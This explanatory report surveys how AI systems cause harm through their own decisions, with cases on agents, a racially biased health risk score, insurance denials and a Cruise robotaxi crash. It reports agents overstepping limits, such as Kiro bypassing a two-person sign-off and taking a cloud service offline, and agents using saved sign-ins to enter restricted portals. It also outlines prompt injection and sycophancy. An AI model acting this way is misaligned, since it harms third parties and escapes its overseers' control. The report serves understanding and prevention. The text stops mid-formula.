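# Harm caused by AI systems' own decisions

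## What counts as harm from an AI system's own decision

An AI system can harm people without anyone attacking it or using it as a weapon. A scoring formula may rank the wrong patients first, a driverless car may make the wrong manoeuvre, a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to someone in distress, or a program with broad access to a company's computers may delete data that nobody asked it to touch. Such harm comes from the system's own decision, meaning a choice among possible outputs or actions that no person ordered it to make or tricked it into making. Even a thermostat makes a decision in this sense when it switches on the heating, and the term implies neither consciousness nor legal responsibility.

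Cyber-attacks, data theft and fraud are different because a person wants the harm, or wants something that requires it. Researchers often call the prevention of unintended harm "AI safety" and the defence against deliberate attackers "AI security", though the terms are used loosely. Even when there is no attacker, the people who built the system or gave it the task may still be responsible for the harm. Usually someone was also supposed to be monitoring the system, and they may be responsible too.

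### Harm, and the people involved in it

The OECD's 2024 policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* separates AI incidents, in which harm happens, from AI hazards, in which it could. Its broad definition of an incident, reproduced by the blog beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human, labour and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI system may lead to these harms "directly or indirectly".

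In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a narrower definition. She counts an event as AI harm only where the system's behaviour is directly linked to the damage. Her study is based on cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on press reports. Her narrower test is the right one for harm from decisions because it excludes damage that no particular output of the system caused, such as the damage a data centre's electricity use may well do.

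The developer is the organisation that builds the system, the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, and the user is whoever interacts with it. In Hoffmann's example, OpenAI builds a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, so OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer, and the insurer's customers are the users. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. A third party is someone who is harmed by the system but neither uses nor runs it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kiro, an Amazon coding agent given a bug to fix, took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service were third parties, since they had never dealt with Kiro.

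*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program built around a language model, in which the model chooses which tools to use and responds to what they return. A language model is software that produces text by predicting what comes next. The tools are other programs, such as a command line, a mail account or a web browser. The model can only produce text on its own, but it can use tools to move money or erase a disk.

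### How a decision comes about

Every AI system has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an output or an action. People write some policies by hand and produce others by training, which adjusts many numbers until the outputs do well on examples.

A scoring formula is the simplest case. Suppose a state grants weekly hours of home care by adding two hours for each daily task a person cannot manage alone and four for each serious diagnosis. Someone with five such tasks and two diagnoses should get 2 × 5 + 4 × 2 = 18 hours. If the software fails to register one diagnosis, they get 14. No official chose to cut those four hours, and perhaps no official knows they were cut. Something similar happened in Arkansas, where an algorithm set care hours for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Hoffmann, the software mishandled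 conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code.

A driving system typically chooses a manoeuvre in several steps. Cameras and other sensors supply measurements, which one part of the software turns into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Another part predicts where each object will go. A planner then compares possible manoeuvres for progress and risk of collision and passes the best one to the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats many times a second. Because the planner relies on the list of objects, it can choose the wrong manoeuvre if the software has mislabelled a pedestrian or lost track of one in a sudden downpour. Some newer systems merge these steps into a single trained network, which makes it harder to find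 where a failure occurred.

A chatbot builds its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. People shape these probabilities rather than writing the replies in advance. They first train the model on a large body of text and then, for most chatbots, reward the answers that human raters prefer. Those ratings are a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, and raters may prefer agreement to accuracy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an experiment in which a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it. The model's verdict matched the user's view 80% of the time, a tendency known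 as sycophancy.

An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model reads its task and writes a command, software executes the command and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. Each turn changes the world as well as the text. Wang, Alam and colleagues break an incident down into a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action and a harm. In one of their cases, the task is to fix a bug, the hazard is a set of software tests wired to a live database, the action is running the tests, and the harm is the loss of the data. A competent programmer would also run the tests after fixing a bug. Of the 72 real-world incidents of harm they studied, 62 had no attacker and followed roughly this pattern, in which the agent did what the task called for and missed an ordinary hazard.

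The system chooses such a step itself, but the deployer partly determines how far the step's effects can reach. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that a person's chances of noticing an agent's failure, halting it and reversing the damage depend on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever configures the deployment sets that amount, and the same model can fail differently on the same task under different settings.

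### One exposed database, four ways

Suppose a company's customer database ends up in the wrong hands. A thief may have broken in with a stolen password, or planted text in a document that told the company's AI agent to send the records to an outside address. An employee with a grudge may have ordered the agent to leak them. Or nobody may have intended a leak, but when someone asked the agent to publish a sales report, it put the whole database online too.

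Two questions sort these cases. Did any person intend the harm? And who selected the harmful act?

| What happened | Did a person intend the harm? | Who selected the harmful act? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Yes, the thief | The thief |
| Planted text | Yes, the thief | The agent, steered by the thief's text |
| Ordered leak | Yes, the employee | The employee; the agent carried it out |
| Unasked publication | No | The agent |

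Only the publication that nobody asked for is plainly harm from an AI system's own decision. The break-in could have happened without AI. The leak that the employee ordered is misuse because leaking was the employee's idea, though a better agent might have refused.

The planted text is a mixed case. Security researchers call the technique prompt injection, and as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains, it lets an attacker influence an agent without controlling it directly. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Their catalogue records who acted separately from how the event came to light, which comes close to separating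 the two questions. They count the agent as the actor whenever the system makes the consequential request with no human choice in between, and they reserve the label "safety failure" for events that no adversary triggered. The case of the thief's planted text therefore counts as agent action but not as a safety failure.

### Where the classifications disagree

Hoffmann's scheme divides six mechanisms of harm by intent. The three intentional mechanisms are harm by design, where the developer builds a system to do harm (weapons, or apps that fake nude images); misuse, where the user uses a system to do harm against the developer's wishes; and attacks on AI systems. The three unintentional mechanisms are AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and bias; failures of human oversight, where the people responsible for catching a bad output miss it; and integration harm, where a system works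 as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. For instance, Starbucks used scheduling software that fitted shifts to predicted customer traffic, and staff got short notice and hours that varied widely.

The unrequested publication is an unintentional harm, but its exact category depends on the facts. It is an AI failure if the agent misread which files to publish, and a failure of oversight if a manager approved the upload without looking at it. If the agent followed a routine that made every attachment public, it is better described as integration harm. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms to operate at once, so it could be all three.

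Shah and colleagues also ask which actor has bad intent, but they add the question of whether the system knows it is causing harm. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

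A system "knows," in their sense, when the reason for its harmful output lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. This definition claims less about minds than the word suggests. The system need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a detector to find the reason in the model's internal activity. Their example of a mistake is a joke about death that lands badly because the user is at a funeral and nobody had told the system. In the database case, publishing the records is a mistake if nothing available to the agent showed that the destination was public. It is misalignment if training had rewarded finished tasks so heavily that the agent went ahead despite signs that the records were private.

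The two schemes classify bias differently. Hoffmann puts biased outputs among AI failures, along with ordinary malfunctions. Shah and colleagues class a loan system that disproportionately rejects minority applicants as misaligned, because the reason for the rejections is inside the model. They count this as knowledge, which they admit is an expansive use of the term, and "misaligned" here does not imply that the system is scheming. Their classification helps show where to look for a problem, since inspecting the model can reveal misalignment, while finding a mistake also requires examining the model's surroundings.

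*When it comes to AI incidents*, an OECD blog post that does not represent the organisation's views, sorts incidents more simply, into accidents and attacks. In one accident, a traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person was fined. In one attack, an AI trading agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, after someone allegedly fed it fraudulent prompts. The post treats security as a subgroup of safety, with malicious people as an added difficulty. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) treats them as separate properties, defining a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm and a secure system as one that withstands intentional attack. A driverless car can be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hackers, and a medical system can guard its data perfectly but give biased results. *AI Risk Management Should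 Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by what needs protecting, with safety protecting the world from the system and security protecting the system from malicious outsiders.

How the theft through planted text is classified depends on the choice of axis. Hoffmann and the OECD authors would call it an attack. The coding rules of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, make it misuse by a third party, since they cover an attacker acting "on or through the system". Qi and colleagues treat the cause as a security failure and the resulting damage as a safety matter. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a proposal for tracing agents to the accounts that run them, separates benign failures from deliberate abuse by the operator. The theft would count as a benign failure there, because the company running the agent meant no harm. It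 does not fit easily into Shah and colleagues' categories, because they define misuse by the user's intent and the thief is not the user.

Much of this disagreement is about whether to ask first who intended the harm, which points to the thief, or what selected the act, which points to the AI agent. Some researchers leave such cases out. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise a system, while granting that these can be related to the incidents it covers.

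### What separates it from attack, theft and fraud

An AI system that does harm often already has authorized access. Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access and got past a rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. Passwords and firewalls do little to stop a program that holds valid credentials. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow from computer security the idea of treating the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does.

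Shah and colleagues credit police forces and the threat of prison with making deliberate attacks unappealing to most people, but such threats can't deter a scoring formula. Training resembles punishment in that it makes penalised outputs less likely, but it does this by changing the policy itself, not by deterring it. Legal penalties can still influence the companies involved. Theft and fraud also benefit someone, and Hoffmann points out that a motivated actor gives prevention a definite target. Unintentional harm often lacks such a target, so preventing it has to involve more people and more kinds of measures.

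AI systems can also repeat a mistake more uniformly than human employees usually do, because a developer can run many copies of one model and they all share its weaknesses. Different models can share a weakness too. Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents on five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The agents made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions. In the rebuild of an incident in which an OpenAI agent had accessed Australian government health portals, the agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

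Repair is also less straightforward than in ordinary software, where an engineer can often find the faulty line and ship a patch. Hoffmann, writing about security flaws, notes that machine learning models are harder to patch because their behaviour is probabilistic and depends on data, so an effective patch may not exist, may cost too much, or may make something else worse. The same features make unforced errors harder to fix. The remedy may be to retrain the system, tighten its permissions, or give it a different job.

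Qi and colleagues describe the contrast mathematically. Let L be the loss, a number that measures how bad an outcome is. Work on accidents tries to reduce the average loss, E[L], over the situations a system will ordinarily meet. Work on attacks tries to reduce the maximum of L over everything an adversary might do. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary uses barely changes the average, but an attacker who controls what triggers it can cause it every time. Accidents and attacks also differ in the case for secrecy. The OECD authors observe that when few people know of a security weakness, there is a case for keeping it quiet until engineers have fixed it. That reason doesn't apply to an accident such as a camera misreading a shirt, because knowing about it doesn't help anyone mount an attack.

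### The objection that the line blurs

Real cases may not fit these categories neatly. Hoffmann treats intent as binary for convenience but concedes that it is a spectrum. Negligence and reckless disregard of obvious danger fall between unforeseeable accidents and intended harm, and outsiders seldom see the records that would show which occurred. She presumes that harm is unintentional unless evidence shows otherwise. This rule is workable, but it favors companies that keep their records private.

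Users also blur the distinction. Qi and colleagues mention people who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, as happened with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed publicly in 2016. One kind of flaw can also lead to the other. An agent that trusts whatever it reads has what Lin and colleagues would call a safety defect, and the thief exploits that defect by planting text. Some events look like cyber-attacks but have no human attacker. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts how AI models under test gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

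The cause of a harm can still determine the remedy. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a garbled message that looks the same to the recipient whether noise on the line or an eavesdropper altered it. If the cause is noise, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the recipient can compute it again and compare. If the cause is an eavesdropper, the sender needs a secret key, because the eavesdropper can alter the message and recompute the checksum to match.

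Wang, Alam and colleagues supply experimental evidence. They built each incident twice, once with the hazard that the original report blamed and once without it, and took the difference in how often harm followed:

τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

Removing the hazard reduced harm to 1% of sessions or less, so the task alone did not cause the harm. Defences against prompt injection search for planted instructions, and the incidents without an attacker contain none. A warning after each tool result that named the hazard and its consequence did help, lowering harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%.

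A remedy for one kind of harm can raise the risk of another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning models with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are discussing far more powerful future systems, but the exposed database shows the same problem on a small scale. An agent that follows instructions more faithfully is less likely to publish records unasked but more likely to obey the employee who orders the leak.

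Some precautions help whatever the cause. An agent that cannot reach the live database cannot leak it, whether for a thief, for an employee or by accident. Asking the user to confirm an action helps against most causes, and in the replications the five models caused no harm when this safeguard was in place. It should stop the planted text from causing harm, and probably the unasked publication too, but it would not stop the employee, who would approve the action.

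## A health risk score that passed over sicker Black patients

Asking someone to confirm each action does little good when every action looks correct. American hospitals have used a commercial risk score to help choose patients for extra care, and a doctor looking at one patient's score would rarely have had reason to object. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) showed that among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

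They could show this because they had the scores, the data behind them, the quantity the developer had trained the software to predict, and the patients' medical records. Outsiders rarely get this information. They did not name the product or its maker, as Scientific American noted in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, and eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment on the results.

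### From need to cost

The score helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Hospitals would ideally choose the patients who would benefit most, but they can't measure that benefit directly because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. They instead assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use software to predict who those patients will be. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

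A forecasting program needs a label, the measurable quantity it learns to predict. No database records need for care directly, so the developer used total medical spending in the coming year. Cost became the proxy objective, much as raters' approval is for chatbots. The choice was understandable because insurers record what they pay, sick people generally cost more than healthy ones, and saving money was part of the programmes' purpose. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, also used cost prediction as its measure of accuracy when it compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

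The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year to predict the next year's costs. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically flagged patients at or above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme. If a patient scored between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their doctor received background information and was asked to consider enrolling them.

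### An accurate forecast and the wrong patient

Suppose a programme has two places and three candidates. Ann and Bea have four chronic illnesses each, and Carl has three. Ann and Carl are White, and their insurer pays about $3,000 a year for each illness. Bea is Black. She can't easily leave work for appointments, and she has stopped seeing a specialist who dismissed her pain, so her insurer pays only about $2,000 a year for each illness.

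| Patient | Chronic illnesses | Predicted cost | Actual cost | Gets a place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $12,000 | $12,000 | Yes |
| Carl | 3 | $9,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Bea | 4 | $8,000 | $8,000 | No |

The forecasts are perfect, yet Carl gets a place ahead of Bea, who is sicker than he is and exactly as ill as Ann. Had the label been the number of illnesses, Ann and Bea would have got the places. (The spending gap is wider here than in the real data, to keep the arithmetic short.)

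Let H be a patient's number of illnesses and s the spending on each, so that the cost is s × H. A patient with a cost score of R then has H = R / s illnesses, so at the same score, a patient with a lower s has more illnesses. Bea would need six illnesses to match Ann's score of $12,000. A more accurate model of cost would not help her, because it would only reproduce the difference in spending per illness more closely.

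Bea's doctor would see a prediction of $8,000 and, a year later, bills for $8,000. An auditor checking Carl's score would find nothing wrong either. The problem becomes visible only when someone compares the health of many Black and white patients with equal scores, which requires information about health as well as bills. It can occur without anyone intending it. Leaving race out of the inputs could not prevent it, because the software learned from bills that already reflected unequal spending.

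### What the patients' records showed

Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, and every one of them had insurance. For a score R and an outcome Y, they counted the score as unbiased between White (W) and Black (B) patients if

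E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B],

meaning that patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race.

Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs, but the Black patients were clearly sicker. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed worse health among Black patients, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors record diagnoses.

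Spending links the two results. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than White patients' care. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and specialist care, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain the difference, because everyone in the sample was insured. The paper suggests that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. It cites a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

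The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score had displaced. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase overstates what fixing the algorithm would achieve, though people often quote it as the effect of a fix. The swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being forecast, which could not have been known in advance.

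Three new models give a more realistic guide. The researchers trained them on the hospital's own data, changing only the label, and tested them on patients held back from training.

| Label | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
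| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new group accounted for somewhat less of the hospital's spending, which matters only if the programme is meant to target spending.

Doctors had the chance to correct for the score's bias but barely did. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. According to the paper, doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but its own test gives a p-value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. These comparisons leave out administrative rules on eligibility, so they don't show exactly how much freedom the doctors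 had to choose differently.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients nationwide. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company trained the same model on the same inputs to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

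This is strong evidence about whom the score selected, but weaker evidence of harm to patients' health, because nobody followed the patients who missed out to see how many became sicker for lack of a nurse or an appointment. Those patients lost a better chance of getting into a programme that doctors widely consider effective.

### The developer's choice and the software's

One could reply that the software decided nothing, because people chose cost as the label and set the cut-offs, and the program did what they had specified. The experiments with labels support this, since changing the label, a human choice, removed most of the bias. The developer also had some warning. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients had lower health spending at the same level of need.

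Still, no person put Carl ahead of Bea. The developer picked a label, and training determined how much each diagnosis and past bill counted toward the ranking. There is no evidence that anybody knew how Black and white patients would compare in that ranking. The selection was therefore the system's own decision, but most of the fault lies with the people who chose the label and did not check the scores against patients' health.

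*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) spreads the blame more widely. It suggests that data scientists may have missed how unequal access to care would affect costs, that compliance teams may have lacked the knowledge to audit for it, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect undertreatment. This is conjecture, though the enrolment figures are consistent with the suggestion about clinicians.

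*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, states that biased algorithms affect diagnosis and care, "often unbeknownst to users". Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, observe that most attempts to reduce bias have adjusted the model or its cut-offs, and few have addressed the data. They propose a measure based on learning curves, which show how a model improves with more examples. The risk score supports their emphasis on data, because its model worked well and the bias came from the label.

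### nH Predict and the length of a hospital patient's recovery

Insurers also use predictions to manage how long they pay for a patient's recovery. In the best-known case, it is disputed whether any harm was unintended. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

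Patients and their families sued UnitedHealthcare in November 2023. Their central allegation, quoted by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, is that the insurer used AI "in place of real medical professionals" to deny care wrongfully. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), by the insurance industry critic Wendell Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

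The plaintiffs' most quoted figure is a "90% error rate". According to Potter, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both alleged figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% rate can't be applied to the denials that weren't appealed, but those denials weren't necessarily right. A high reversal rate also doesn't indicate that an algorithm was responsible, because reversals on appeal are common across Medicare Advantage insurers. By Potter's figures, patients of all these insurers appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

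UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), based on sworn statements from its staff. It describes nH Predict as a planning tool and says that care coordinators, usually nurses or therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. According to the company, they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who alone deny coverage and do so without relying on nH Predict.

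Even on this account, the program may influence denials. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the facility, and a review can lead to a referral to a physician and then a denial. An estimate that is too short could therefore cause an early referral, even if the physician never sees the estimate. Potter also reports, from internal documents, that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is accurate, managers required staff to meet the forecast, and much of the resulting harm would come from that decision rather than from the program's own.

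The clearest outside evidence comes from a Senate investigation. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites the investigators' finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Like the bias in the risk score, this change is visible only across many patients. But UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth's staff, procedures and software at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't show which of them caused it. Inpatient rehabilitation hospitals might offer a comparison, because naviHealth also manages care there but, according to the company, doesn't use nH Predict. The court refused the plaintiffs' request for documents on policies at those hospitals, finding no evidence that they were relevant.

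No court has yet found that nH Predict denied anyone care. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In September 2025 the court refused to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to that question, as Becker's Payer Issues reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over documents on the program's development and purpose, on government investigations, and on the work of its internal AI Review Board.

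The case was still at this stage in September 2026. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for plans that lacked the human review they had been promised. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for September 1, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its answer, over the plaintiffs' objection, to add the defence that regulators had already approved its prices. The company denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026). The court's May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. The judge has since invited proposals to extend the timetable. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists related suits against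 two other insurers, Humana and Cigna.

A trial may establish who made the coverage decisions but not whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate. The court exempted the program's data, rules and source code from disclosure because it did not consider them relevant to the contract claims. Obermeyer and colleagues used that kind of material to trace the risk score's bias to its label.

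## A driverless car that dragged an injured pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. Investigators had the kind of internal records that the court in the UnitedHealth case exempted from disclosure. The taxi had logged what its cameras and sensors picked up, so engineers could later time many of its decisions to a hundredth of a second.

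Most public information about the crash comes from a filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities commission. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a technical review by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise paid for the technical review, and Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre at Stanford, says that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its review is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines in the two documents and advises readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light. Admissions in the documents are therefore stronger evidence than the excuses.

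### From the green light to the final stop

The Cruise car, with nobody inside, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, next to a Nissan with a human driver in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars accelerated towards the far side of the junction, where a woman stepped into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, and its driver later fled.

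The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
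| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| +1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It starts to pull over | rises to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

### What the car detected before it hit her

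The software had been tracking the woman for half a minute before the crash. As she walked in front of the car, a trained model predicted that she would be out of the way in time, and the car more than doubled its speed while she was still in its lane. The prediction was right, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed left less room to react to whatever happened next.

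About 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's forecasts put the woman and the Nissan on paths that could collide, but it did not use this information. According to Exponent, the planner checked whether either of them was likely to get in the Cruise car's way, but not whether they might hit each other. So the car did not slow down in response to a violent collision one lane away, in full view of its cameras. It held its speed for about a second and then sped up slightly.

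The software began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan's impact, presumably because a body tumbling over a car's roof looks little like a person walking. It last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car braked only because something was in the road ahead, and the software could no longer reliably identify it.

Exponent calculates that the car would have avoided any contact with the pedestrian if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react instantly, but it took about half a second to react. It would have had two more seconds if the software had treated the Nissan's collision as a reason to brake. Exponent concludes in its summary that even then the impact "may not have been avoidable", which is hard to reconcile with its own calculation.

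A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent allows a driver 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, which is at least 3.1 seconds in total. The Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. But the estimate assumes the driver was going as fast as the Cruise car, and one who had slowed for her in the crosswalk might have had time to stop. Koopman also complains that the review uses inconsistent standards, since it excuses the car's failure to brake by human reaction times after crediting it with a machine's confidence when it accelerates.

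### Why it moved again

After an impact, the software's collision detection subsystem determines what the car does next. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the response depends on what the car has hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seems. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is. A frontal collision with a pedestrian would have triggered an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side collision, which it ranked as less severe, so it began what Cruise called an outermost lane stop.

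The subsystem made this error because it got her position wrong. It worked out the point of impact from the object tracks it had just before the collision. By then she was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar (sensors that measure distance with laser light) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the available track put her beside the car. Losing track of what she was did not cause the error, because when choosing a response the subsystem treats everything that isn't a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a vulnerable person.

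Even a side collision would not have required the car to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end. But the digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for a twentieth of a second and set off again.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. Two seconds into the pull-over, a wheel was spinning because her body was resisting the car's motion. Two seconds later, the mismatch between the wheels' rotations put the car into a "degraded state", a mode intended for malfunctions, which stopped it, although the software still had not recognized that she was there. By Koopman's reading of the documents, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the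 mismatch had not triggered that mode.

### The case the design left out

Pulling over is sensible after most crashes, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another collision or hold up an ambulance. Engineers call the state the car is trying to reach a "minimal risk condition", though Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. He also suggests that Cruise may have preferred its cars to keep moving because it had drawn heavy public criticism for cars that stalled and blocked San Francisco's streets.

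The trade-off can be put in a line of algebra. Let p be the probability that someone is under the car, D the harm of dragging them, and B the harm expected from staying in the lane. Moving is the better choice only if

p × D < B, or p < B / D.

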